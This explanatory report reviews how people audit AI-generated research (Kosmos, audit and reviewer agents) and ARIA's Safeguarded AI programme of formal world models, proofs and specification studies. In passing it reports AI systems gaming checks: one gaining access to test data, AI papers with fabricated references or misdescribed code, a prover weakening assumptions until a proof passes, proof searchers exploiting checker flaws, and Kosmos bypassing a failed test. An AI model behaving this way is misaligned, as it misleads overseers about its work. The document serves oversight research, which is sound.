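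The heart study had both kinds of problem. Kosmos and human researchers each identified 32 proteins that may affect scarring of the heart muscle, and 31 were the same. However, one test the scientists had requested failed because of errors in data handling, and Kosmos switched to another method without repairing the test. A reviewer can find this failure in the run's record. Kosmos also suggested that a genetic variant interferes with a binding site on a protein's RNA. The researchers looked for that site in current prediction databases and did not find it. A reviewer who only followed the links from the claim might not have checked those databases.

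A link to one notebook also doesn't show the other analyses in the run. If each of 166 analyses tested one effect that did not exist, at the usual 5% threshold, about eight would look significant by chance. The notebook behind one of those eight might contain no mistakes, so the reviewer also has to know how many other effects Kosmos tested to judge the result. This probably matters more in long runs, where Kosmos is more likely to pursue spurious correlations, according to the launch announcement.

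In *Science One Framework* (2026), Meng and Pfister of Google ask that every claim have a recorded chain of evidence and that the chain support the claim. Software can check much of the first requirement and some of the second. Their automated audit of 75 AI-written papers found that, for some systems, up to 21% of references were to papers that did not exist. It also found papers that described sophisticated algorithms when the code ran a simple rule of thumb.

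Another experiment suggests that reviewers need such records. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a test by Luo and colleagues on AI research with hidden flaws in its methods. Audits that used only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing on a balanced set of cases. With the files from the research process, accuracy rose to 81.5%, though nearly one verdict in five was still wrong.

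### An outside audit

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) published an independent audit, *When AI Does Science*, in the same month that Kosmos appeared. They rebuilt the analyses behind three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated from public data on radiation, then repeated each analysis with randomly chosen genes. The activity of many genes rises and falls together, so a random gene can correlate with an outcome it has no special connection to. A gene that Kosmos singles out should therefore correlate more strongly with the outcome than random genes do.

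| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict the response of the p53 system | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation represses one group of genes | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
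| Twelve genes predict whether prostate cancer returns | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% |

Nusrat and Nusrat count one finding as supported (CDO1), one as uncertain (the 12 genes) and one as false (DNA repair). They count OGT and CDO1 together because both belonged to the same hypothesis. Counting them separately makes the result slightly worse, with only one of four claims clearly passing.

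Their verdict on DNA repair is probably too strong. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two rankings would match perfectly, in the same or reverse order, one time in 12 by chance. Data from so few cell lines could never have given strong evidence for the hypothesis, and can't do much to refute it either. The mistake was presenting the hypothesis as a finding, which a reviewer could have spotted from the number of cell lines.

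The CDO1 result deserves some caution too. Of 10,000 random genes, 39 did at least as well. If Kosmos chose CDO1 because it stood out in these 16 cell lines, showing that it stands out in them adds little. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos and that new data or experiments would be a better test.

The prostate result is the most useful for a reviewer because an ordinary check would have passed it. Its concordance, the share of patient pairs that the score puts in the right order, was 0.613, which is modest given that guessing gives 0.5. A standard test linked the 12 genes to recurrence with p = 0.007, but 37% of random 12-gene sets had an effect at least as large. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the genes mostly reflect how fast the tumour's cells are dividing, as many other sets would. A reviewer could follow every link, rerun the code and get the same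 p-value without learning that random gene sets often do as well.

Three hypotheses from one field are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is wrong, but they show that a reviewer may need to add an analysis missing from the report. A computer can draw random genes in minutes, but someone has to know that random genes are the right comparison. Nusrat and Nusrat point out that even this comparison is a simplification, because genes in the same pathway do not behave independently.

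### From finished reports to conversation

In *How We Built Kosmos*, White, Skarlinski and colleagues (May 2026) describe a redesigned version of Kosmos. The original, which they now call "Legacy Kosmos", took one prompt and worked alone. The new version discusses the approach with the user, builds a website to show its progress and takes feedback as it works. They also describe the world model as the agent's predictions of how experiments will turn out, which is closer to the usual meaning of the term than a store of summaries.

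A scientist can now object to a wrong result before Kosmos spends hours building on it, but the scientist still has to recognise the error. The progress website may not help much with this, because Kosmos writes it and can make the same mistakes there as in a report.

White and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the new version, so it is unknown whether taking feedback has made the findings more reliable. The 79.4% from 2025 is a poor guide to the new version's accuracy because the design and the language models have changed. Companies are adopting the system anyway. In its announcement of an agreement with the drug company Pfizer, Edison Scientific describes Kosmos as a "collaborative AI scientist" that will inform critical decisions in research and development.

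*BixBench3* (Koch, 2026), a benchmark from the company, shows how much can go wrong after a scientist has made the main decisions. It fixes the research question and general methods in advance and has AI agents carry out the analyses behind 20 published biology studies, starting from raw data. The best of 13 language models reproduced about half of the required results. Across all the models, the average score was 0.30 for results taken directly from the raw data and 0.24 for those that needed three or more stages of analysis. The grading is strict, and the benchmark tested language models rather than Kosmos, but a scientist who guides only the choice of question would still have to check how the analysis was carried out.

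### Does steering help?

Studies of other research systems suggest that human guidance can improve the work, though they mostly measure something other than whether the findings are true. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, built a system that stops between rounds of research so that a scientist can choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis. With an expert steering it, the system developed a better model than it did alone for predicting the effects of protein mutations. The steered model did better than all but one of 106 published alternatives. The researchers could measure the model's performance on data withheld from the system, but a scientist with an open question about brain ageing has no such data.

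*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven levels of human involvement on ten machine-learning topics. Targeted input at important decisions produced better papers than either leaving the system alone or approving every stage. The system can also learn when to pause for a decision, and it pauses less often at stages where the researcher usually approves. A researcher who approves without reading will therefore see fewer decisions. The robot monitor has the same weakness, because it calls people less often when they intervene less.

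Results from *PaperClaw* (2026) are less encouraging for human guidance. A guided run and an autonomous run both scored 7.0 for overall quality. Another autonomous draft, which stalled before producing any measured results, scored 3.0, and *PaperClaw* concludes that human guidance mainly helps the weakest runs. The guided and autonomous runs were on different topics, so even their equal scores are hard to interpret.

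The kind of feedback seems to matter a good deal. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a research agent designed benchmarks meant to be difficult for AI models. On one of them, a model scored 90 when the agent had received no human feedback on its proposal, 84.4 after general feedback and 43.5 after detailed feedback. Detailed feedback made the benchmark harder by at least 28 points in all six comparisons. This suggests that detailed feedback such as "compare these 12 genes with random sets" is much more useful to an agent than general feedback such as "be more rigorous", although a harder benchmark is not necessarily a better one.

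A system could also ask for help when it reaches a decision that needs expertise. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, describe one that pauses when results contradict each other, when the same evidence supports competing conclusions, or when the next steps lead in incompatible directions. This would direct attention to interpretation, where Kosmos was weakest. But the system has to notice the conflict first, and it may confidently misread a result without any conflict appearing. The researchers benchmarked only the data-analysis agent, so they did not measure whether the pauses helped.

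### Using AI to check AI

If reviewing 100 claims takes days, a scientist will want another AI system to do some of it. *DiscoveryAgent* saves a version of the code and results at every step. Separate audit agents can search this history, answer questions about a claim and rerun the analysis behind it. Auditors of formal world models would need similar versioned records of those models.

In one case, audit agents revealed that the system had gained access to test data while developing a model, so its apparent performance could have been misleading. The team identified the round in which this happened, went back to an earlier version, blocked the access and repeated the affected work. With only a final report, they might have discovered the problem without knowing which later findings to discard.

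Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help people find errors. Scientists working with audit agents identified 14 times as many valid errors as scientists reviewing manually. When the researchers planted errors, the proportion of reported findings that matched a planted error was nine times as high among participants with an audit agent as among those with only the paper and the code. These effects are very large, but participants with audit agents had both better records and AI assistance, so the results do not show how much each contributed. The ratios also do not show how many errors both groups missed, and planted errors may be easier to find than a slightly overstated interpretation.

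AI reviewers can raise good objections without a person's help. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists rated criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A reviewer based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. AI reviewers also found problems that no human had raised, and these made up 26% of the issues. But AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with one another far more than human reviewers' did.

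That overlap limits the value of adding more AI reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges who made the same errors so often that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. A reviewer built on the same language model as the AI scientist might also share its mistakes, much as the testing agents in *Agent2World* could miss whatever the developer had missed.

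Automated reviewers can also approve work that they should reject. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which automated review accepted 10 of 37 papers written by AI agents, and about six of the ten contained fabricated or unsupported claims. The developers of FARS, a fully automated research system, instead used human experts and also audited the files behind each paper (*FARS*, 2026), because AI-written papers can describe methods that differ from the code. An expert might find such a description sensible and have no reason to open the code.

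*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites another study in which AI agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. If the same is true of AI-written science, an audit agent would probably notice that Kosmos had mixed up the mice, but a biologist would still have to decide whether one percentage point of membrane fat could protect the brain.

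## Auditing formal world models in the Safeguarded AI programme

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, even if nobody trusts the system that wrote it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, hopes to use such proofs to make AI-built software and machinery dependable. In its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, AI systems would write models and proofs, a computer would check the proofs, and people would audit what it can't check.

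### A valid proof about the wrong tank

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, set out a design with three main components. The first is a formal world model, with rules written in exact mathematics. The second is a specification, which states what must or must not happen. The third is a certificate, which is evidence that a simple program can check to confirm that the modelled system meets its specification.

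Suppose an AI controller looks after a waterworks tank that holds 1,000 litres. Once a minute it reads the level, x, and opens or shuts the inlet valve. The world model has two rules:

- If the valve is open, the next level is at most x + 20.
- If the valve is shut, the next level is at most x.

Under the specification, the level must never exceed 1,000 litres, and the controller opens the valve only when x is 980 or less. The certificate has to cover two cases. If the level is 980 or less, it can rise to at most 980 + 20 = 1,000. If the level is above 980 but no more than 1,000, the valve is shut and the level can't rise. A tank that starts within the limit therefore stays within it.

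Now suppose a storm raises the pressure in the pipe and water flows in at 35 litres a minute. At 975 litres the controller opens the valve, and within a minute ten litres have spilled over the top. The proof is valid and the checker was right to accept it, but the proof assumes a slower inflow, so it does not guarantee that the real tank won't overflow.

A specification can also be wrong. Dalrymple's example limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Somebody has to define "nothing" for the tank. If it means leaving the valve open, the tank would overflow without the AI too, so every controller passes. If it means keeping the valve shut, the controller is responsible for every overflow. The checker would accept a valid proof under either definition.

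### What the proof leaves to people

Let ε be the highest probability of an overflow that the certificate allows, and let δ be the probability that the model or specification is wrong in a way that matters. Then

P(overflow) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is 0.1% and δ is 5%, the limit is 5.1%. A far better proof, with ε at one in a million, lowers the limit only to about 5%, while halving δ instead lowers it to 2.6%. Nobody can measure δ precisely, and not every wrong assumption causes a flood, but once the proof is good, most of the remaining improvement has to come from auditing.

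Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director, reaches the same conclusion in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that as proof-writing grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

For the tank, this trusted base includes the inflow limit, the capacity, the accuracy of the level sensor and the assumption that the valve closes on command. It also includes the specification, which a controller could satisfy by never opening the valve, leaving the town without water. Someone also has to confirm that the installed controller is the one in the proof. The proof checker is part of the trusted base too. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity projects, warns that AI systems searching for proofs will find any flaws in the checkers, and invites teams to verify them.

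An AI system that can't find a proof might also change the assumptions. If it fails to prove the tank safe with an inflow of up to 35 litres a minute, it could lower the limit to 20 and succeed. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because a system that revises its work until a proof succeeds will tend to end up with assumptions that make the proof easier. Ammann plans for software that keeps a history of changes, including abandoned attempts, so an auditor could look for assumptions that changed shortly before a proof succeeded. Requiring a person to approve each such change would be safer still.

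### From gatekeeper to toolkit

In 2024 the programme's central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. Specially adapted AI models would help experts write world models and specifications, search for proofs, and train controllers that were easy to verify. Dalrymple wrote that the world models "must be audited by teams of humans", so the modelling language had to be readable by people as well as suitable for proofs. Groups of stakeholders would decide which risks were acceptable and whether each system could go into use. Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration would help persuade rival developers and governments to use frontier AI only inside systems with such guarantees.

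ARIA then offered £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software behind the design and the interfaces through which people would use it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals from that February, lists the uses it had in mind for the interfaces:

- drawing safety specifications out of a range of stakeholders;
- writing models and specifications with an AI assistant;
- auditing, reviewing and editing scientific models;
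- updating models and specifications after a counterexample or shortfall;
- reviewing proven guarantees alongside sample rollouts;
- watching whether incoming data still fit the model.

ARIA planned to have other teams in the programme review the interfaces for relevance, usefulness and performance. These reviews can identify a clumsy tool, but they can't show whether an engineer using it would overlook the wrong inflow rate.

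In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities a dedicated team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive anyway. The 2026 thesis records that £18 million moved from this strand to tooling. The thesis also drops the early hope of an international consensus around gatekeepers, which Ammann considers less likely than before, and focuses on making society more resilient.

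The human role grew as a result. In the early plan, experts audited the model behind a particular controller. In the new plan, a small team steers and audits a much larger number of AI agents that produce code, models and proofs. One aim is to use AI where a person must now be in the loop at every step. People would review fewer individual actions and more of the assumptions behind them. A mistake in an audit would matter more because nobody would check each action afterwards.

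### Six jobs for a water engineer

Ammann names six abilities that the interfaces should give people, most of them developed from the 2025 list. These are goals for the tools, but the tank example gives an idea of what an expert would do with each ability.

Authoring means writing the model together with an AI system, moving between ordinary language, diagrams and mathematics. A water engineer might describe a tank in a few sentences, look at the diagram the system draws, and add a second inlet it left out.

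Elicitation draws out goals and knowledge that nobody has written down. When the assistant asks what else must never happen, the engineer might realise that an empty tank would burn out the pump. The person who knows about the storms may be a night-shift operator, whom the assistant would also have to interview.

In an audit, people test the assumptions the guarantee depends on. A good tool would show the engineer the smallest change that breaks the proof. For the tank, any inflow above 20 litres a minute would break it, so there is no safety margin. The engineer could look up the highest inflow on record, find that it was 35, and reject the model.

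Scalable oversight is for work that happens too fast for a person to follow. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes overnight, and 999 of them affect only the proofs. The engineer can skip those because the checker verifies them. If the remaining change lowers the inflow limit, the engineer needs the tool to list it first and show which agent made it and why.

The next step is iteration, which means revising the model and everything that depends on it. With a limit of 35 litres a minute, the old certificate fails because 980 + 35 is 1,015. The AI system proposes opening the valve only at 965 litres or below, and the engineer checks that this still leaves enough water for the morning peak.

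Runtime monitoring compares the real system with the model while the system operates. If a fault lets in 50 litres a minute and the level jumps from 600 to 650, the monitor can raise an alarm, because the model allows a rise of at most 35. The engineer can then switch to a backup controller that opens the valve only at 900 litres or below. This is safe for inflows of up to 100 litres a minute, though the tank then stores less water. But if the tank held 960 litres when the fault began, it would overflow before the next reading. Robots that check their predictions against what they observe can also detect a fault too late.

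### CatColab, Petrinaut and Brunch

Some of the programme's tools already work in a limited way. Topos Institute's *CatColab* is a shared notebook in which people build models from text, diagrams and equations. Users first choose a "logic", a modelling language for a particular kind of problem. CatColab keeps the model separate from simulations and other results, so an auditor can distinguish what users assumed from what the software calculated.

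The June 2026 version lets users join stock-and-flow diagrams, which show quantities and the flows between them. The waterworks could model its tank and the town's pipes separately, then connect the two models at the tank. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), the software can also draw a summary of how a model's parts fit together, and it keeps a timestamped history of edits. It has an experimental feature for importing models from Petrinaut. CatColab is still in active development, and its code page carries a warning not to store anything critical in it.

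Ink & Switch's essay on the project, *Changing the frame*, works through an example of how people and language models could share the work. It uses US airline data in three tables: tickets, the directions of travel on each ticket, and individual flights. A language model proposes rules that the data might follow, such as "every ticket has at least one direction of travel". A type checker, a program that tests whether data fit the declared rules, then looks for exceptions. Many, but not all, of the proposed rules hold.

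Checking proposed rules against data is a good way to catch a language model's bad guesses, but agreement with the data doesn't make a rule true in general. If a waterworks has records only from a dry year, the rule "inflow never exceeds 20 litres a minute" may pass every check.

The essay also warns that people are more likely to miss mistakes when a language model creates a formal model, because creating one makes them think through its problems, while reviewing is passive and often boring. It presents no measurements of this, but the worry is plausible for the whole programme, which plans to have AI do most of the writing and people audit it. The essay argues that people should keep working on formal models directly.

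Petrinaut, made by the company HASH, is an editor for Petri nets, diagrams that show how a process advances by moving tokens between places. For the tank, a token could move between "valve open" and "valve shut" while an equation tracks the water level. HASH's *Text-to-simulation* (2026) describes an AI assistant that interviews an expert about the main states and events, what to measure and which scenarios to explore. The assistant then builds a model and corrects any code that doesn't compile. The expert can run the simulation many times, and can audit, edit and approve the diagram.

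If the expert is unsure of something, the assistant can make an educated guess for people to check later. A guessed inflow rate compiles just as well as a measured one, so a later reader may take the guess for a fact unless the diagram clearly marks it. HASH points out that because a Petri net has an exact meaning, there is a real answer to whether it captures the process correctly. Someone who knows the process still has to find that answer.

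Brunch, also from HASH, interviews users about a rough project idea and turns it into a structured specification with requirements and acceptance criteria. Ecosyste.ms' *Brunch* dates the project's code repository to March 2026. In HASH's *Brunch*, the developers call the tool immature and don't yet recommend using it.

HASH claims that experts can get a working model from Petrinaut in minutes instead of days, but its announcement includes no test results. The company has also interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, reports. Those interviews helped HASH to choose applications and build models. They did not test whether people could find errors with the tools, and none of the developers' descriptions of CatColab, Petrinaut or Brunch reports such a test. (Experiments on reading specifications are a separate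 matter.)

### Can anyone model an open setting?

The programme belongs to a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI, which combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for them, mainly on the grounds that tests cover only a finite number of cases. If the tank doesn't overflow in 3,000 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1% (by the usual rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of trials), and that figure applies only to conditions like those in the trials. The two-step proof covers every possible water level and any number of minutes.

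Dalrymple makes the same complaint about standard safety tests of AI models. The tests can reveal problems, but passing them is little evidence of how a model will respond to prompts that nobody tried. Skilled attackers can try more inventive prompts than a fixed set of tests includes, but they can't try everything either.

However, a test on the real tank during a storm would have revealed the faster inflow, which no proof could have done. "Guaranteed" also covers claims of different strengths, and an auditor needs to know which kind is being made. The strongest is a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. The 2024 thesis also accepted estimates that are certain to be right only as computation grows without limit, provided that they include a search for worst cases.

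Critics object that nobody can write a complete world model of an open setting or confirm that it is right. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the world, and that the most worrying AI risks involve systems too complex to model and measure in enough detail. An AI agent that talks to the public is harder to model than a tank with a few pipes, because it can affect people in ways nobody would think to list.

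One reply is that a model doesn't have to be exact to be useful, as long as it includes everything that could happen. The tank's rules give only an upper limit on the inflow, so they cover any slower flow too. The programme's theorists want languages that can express this sort of uncertainty as well as ordinary probabilities. But allowing for more possibilities limits what the controller can safely do. If the inflow could reach 100 litres a minute, the controller can open the valve only when the tank holds 900 litres or less, and if the inflow could be unlimited, the controller could never safely open the valve.

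Wide limits also help only with quantities that are in the model. If somebody fills the tank with a hose through the hatch, the rule for a shut valve is false, however wide the limit on the pipe. A runtime monitor may detect that the level is rising when it shouldn't, but the valve is already shut, so the controller can do nothing more.

A more convincing reply is to choose suitable problems. Dalrymple wanted early applications to be "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", so that the difficulty would come from the number of moving parts rather than gaps in the science. Electricity grids and warehouses seem to meet those conditions. But restricting the problems this way concedes much of the critics' point, since the actions of a general-purpose AI agent in the world at large don't meet them. Ammann also concedes that for scientific subjects such as epidemics and the economy,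 the goal may have to shift from proving a model correct to showing that it is consistent. A consistent model can still be wrong, so an auditor would have much less to rely on.

### Why ARIA turned to cybersecurity

The programme has since moved its main demonstrations to a setting that is much easier to model. ARIA argues that software attacks that consist only of "sending bits through wires" have a limited number of routes, and that people could in principle describe them all. ARIA says it made the change mainly because the problem is urgent, as AI is making attacks cheaper, but the change also avoids the hardest part of the objection.

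There is good evidence that formal proofs can protect software. In an earlier US defence programme called HACMS, systems with formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by experts, including on a crewed helicopter. The obstacle was the amount of labour required. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year.

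AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and for 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use. Newer models would probably do better. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, so it measured how well the models could satisfy a specification, not whether it was the right one.

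ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model (the list of attacks to defend against) may leave out real ones, and that trusted components may fail. For example, one of its suggested projects would verify the software that decides which devices can join a network built on WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections. The proof would show that only authorised devices can find and reach the resources that the rules allow them. It would assume that the process for issuing identities can be trusted, so if an impostor tricked an employee into issuing one, the software would let the impostor in and the proof would still hold. ARIA estimates that attacks relying on phishing, other manipulation of people or compromised suppliers account for 60 to 70% of the cost of cyberattacks.

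ARIA planned to hire an independent team of attackers to look for such gaps. The software teams work in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for the attackers to try to break it, and one week to review the results and choose the next target. The attackers can watch the work from the start, and the software teams must publish all their specifications and proofs.

This exercise would usefully test the trusted base, because a successful attack on a component with valid proofs shows that an assumption failed or that the proof checker has a flaw. Dalrymple's criticism of such exercises still applies, since a week without a successful attack gives little assurance about attacks that nobody tried. ARIA also expected the attackers to deal with three to five building teams at a time, but it has since funded eight projects with £22 million, so the attackers may have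 less time for each project.

The first projects were due to start in September 2026 and all should finish by the end of November 2027, so most of the evidence is still to come. There will be less evidence about physical systems than ARIA first intended, because it has dropped a planned second round of projects in areas such as energy and transport, although the first-round projects can finish. HASH is still working with firms in chemicals and pharmaceuticals, according to Vilkinsons (2026) in *Safeguarded AI*. Ink & Switch, one of the teams building the tools, writes in *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI* that the programme will probably not achieve all of its goals, but that the open-source parts should be valuable anyway.

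### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Engineers can measure an inflow rate, but they can't determine by measurement how much flood risk is acceptable. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a £3.4 million call for social scientists and lawyers, ARIA asked for ways to let the people affected take part in that decision. According to ARIA's project list, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the six chosen teams include one at the University of Warwick that studies how to combine people's safety preferences and one at the AI & Democracy Foundation that works on public deliberation about specifications.

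Suppose a reservoir stands above a village. The water company would accept a 1% chance of an overflow each year, the council 0.1% and the residents 0.01%. Over 30 years, these limits allow a 26%, 3% and 0.3% chance of at least one overflow, respectively. If the median is used, the council's limit applies, and if everyone has a veto, the residents' limit applies. If the company's two subsidiaries join and agree with it, the median becomes 1%. The choice of participants can therefore matter as much as the method for combining their views.

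ARIA is also interested in societal risk curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries already use. These curves limit how often accidents that kill at least a given number of people can happen. For example, a curve might allow an accident with at least one death once every 10,000 years, but one with at least 100 deaths only once every ten million years. This curve requires accidents with 100 times as many deaths to be 1,000 times as rare, because society especially wants to avoid disasters. The public should decide how strongly it wants to avoid them, and its answer can then go into the specification as a number.

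Ammann wants specifications to come close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection. But some choices about risk are in the world model, where the public is unlikely to look. For example, an inflow of 35 litres a minute may be the highest in 20 years of records, but a storm that comes once in 200 years could bring more. An engineer who enters 35 as the limit has decided which storms the guarantee will cover. The residents may have spent months agreeing on a specification without anyone asking them about that limit.

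## Can people tell whether a formal specification is right?

Before people can agree on a specification, they have to understand what it allows. The Safeguarded AI programme relies on auditors who can do this, and many researchers in formal methods assume that people can, because every symbol in a specification has an exact meaning, but there is little evidence for this assumption. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications written in temporal logic, which describes how things change over time. None of the papers had tested this on anyone except its own authors. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) still calls one such language "intuitive", while warning that language models need accurate human supervision when they translate requirements into it.

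### One formula

That language, signal temporal logic (STL), expresses requirements for quantities such as a robot's position or the level in a tank. G[a,b] means "at every moment from a to b", and F[a,b] means "at some moment from a to b".

Suppose a robot moves one square at a time on a grid. It wins if it reaches the goal in column 8, row 2 within 30 steps, and loses if it comes within one square of an opponent, who stands still in column 5, row 5. An engineer writes

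F[0,30](x = 8 ∧ y = 2) ∧ G[0,20](y < 4)

where x is the robot's column, y is its row and ∧ means "and". In plain English, the robot must be at the goal at some step from 0 to 30, and it must stay below row 4 at every step from 0 to 20.

A robot that goes straight along row 2 wins. But the second requirement ends at step 20, so the robot could wait in column 5, row 3 until then, step up next to the opponent, and still reach the goal square by step 26. That path satisfies the formula but loses the game. Changing the 20 to 30 fixes the problem, but a reader has to think of the losing path to notice it.

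### Judging whether a robot will always win

Siu and colleagues gave 62 adults a similar task, based on capture the flag. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 specifications with their starting positions and chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, some plans that meet it lose, or no plan can meet it. Most participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and 13 were familiar with formal methods. All 62 had a tutorial with practice questions and earned more for each correct answer.

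On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%, so they learned something from the specifications. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

Many participants leaned towards calling specifications valid. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they find one winning plan, such as the route along row 2. In a safety audit, accepting an invalid specification is worse than rejecting a valid one, because the auditor approves a specification that permits the failure.

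The researchers compared three formats: raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but format made no significant difference to their accuracy. (English versions of planning models have a similar weakness, since they omit whatever the rules omit.) People who knew formal methods did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. They were also very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

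### Drawing paths before answering

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, in which people learn by working through a problem instead of only reading about it. The 55 participants played a game much like the one above and chose between two answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

One group only read the specifications. The other two had to draw three winning paths that satisfied a specification before calling it valid, or one losing path that satisfied it before calling it invalid. One of these two groups also got software feedback on whether each path met the specification.

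The readers got 62% right, the group that drew without feedback 66%, and the group that drew with feedback 67%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but drawing roughly doubled the time, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. When a specification was invalid, participants had drawn correct paths more often when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. Those who drew correct paths but answered wrongly evidently understood what the formula required of a single path, but hadn't found the path that loses. One participant used a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught.

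This study found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards approval may depend on the task. The bias did appear in a larger study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions about short functions. Assertions are statements about a function's output that a computer can check. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better.

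These rates limit what review can achieve. A reviewer with the same accuracy accepts 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones. If half of the assertions are wrong to begin with, 41% of the accepted ones are still wrong. If a tenth are wrong, review lowers that share to about 7% but also rejects about a quarter of the correct assertions.

Comments in plain English did not help overall. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made matters worse: accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% for no comment at all, and confidence was higher. (The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with complete comments.)

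### Confirming tests instead of reading code

A reviewer can also judge examples. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a system in which a language model writes several candidate programs and some tests, each giving an input and its expected output. Suppose a user wants a function that recognises two lowercase words joined by an underscore. TiCoder might ask whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that accepts that string.

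TiCoder asks first about the test with the highest value of

min(p, f) / max(p, f)

where p is the number of candidate programs that pass the test and f is the number that fail. An even split scores 1, and then either answer removes half of the candidates. With perfect splits, seven answers would be enough to reduce 100 candidates to one.

The user study had 15 participants, nine of them from academia. Each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each one. In every task, they had to pick the correct program out of five or say that none was correct.

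| What the person did first | Correct answers | Average time | Reported mental load (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Judged whether two tests were right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied the outputs for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Even with so few people, the increase from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental load are statistically significant, but the increase to 64% and the differences in time are not. People who judged the tests correctly had only three or four programs left to choose from, which would raise the success rate of a random pick from 20% to between 25% and 33%. That explains only a small part of the improvement. However, the researchers had chosen tests they knew would catch some of the bugs, and a real user would sometimes get less useful tests.

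### Why an example is easier to judge

A person judging an example has to work out only one outcome. Almost anyone shown the robot waiting until step 20 and then walking up to its opponent would see that it loses. They would have to think of that path themselves to find the same fault in the formula.

No study has compared examples and formulas on the same specifications, but some indirect evidence suggests that examples are easier to judge. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, in which people judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants were right more often than the capture-the-flag players, who had to consider every possible plan. The comparison is rough because the participants in the earlier study also had training in logic and only two answers to choose from.

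In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, only 10% of the programmers who saw the hardest faulty assertion recognised that it was wrong. The assertion describes a function that returns the elements two lists share, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the assertion rejects it because it expects the 1 to appear twice. Anyone who tried one example with a repeated number would probably have noticed the error. In a separate study, 10 developers thought aloud as they worked. They mostly looked for such counterexamples to confirm a suspicion they already had, and they gave less scrutiny to assertions that looked right.

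People can get examples wrong too. One TiCoder task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw a test giving 0 as the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] correctly agreed with it. When other participants had to supply the answer, half wrote 3. Some of the people who agreed with 0 might therefore have agreed with 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. After an error like this, TiCoder discards the correct program and keeps some of the wrong ones. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting people skip a test when they are unsure.

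### What ten examples leave open

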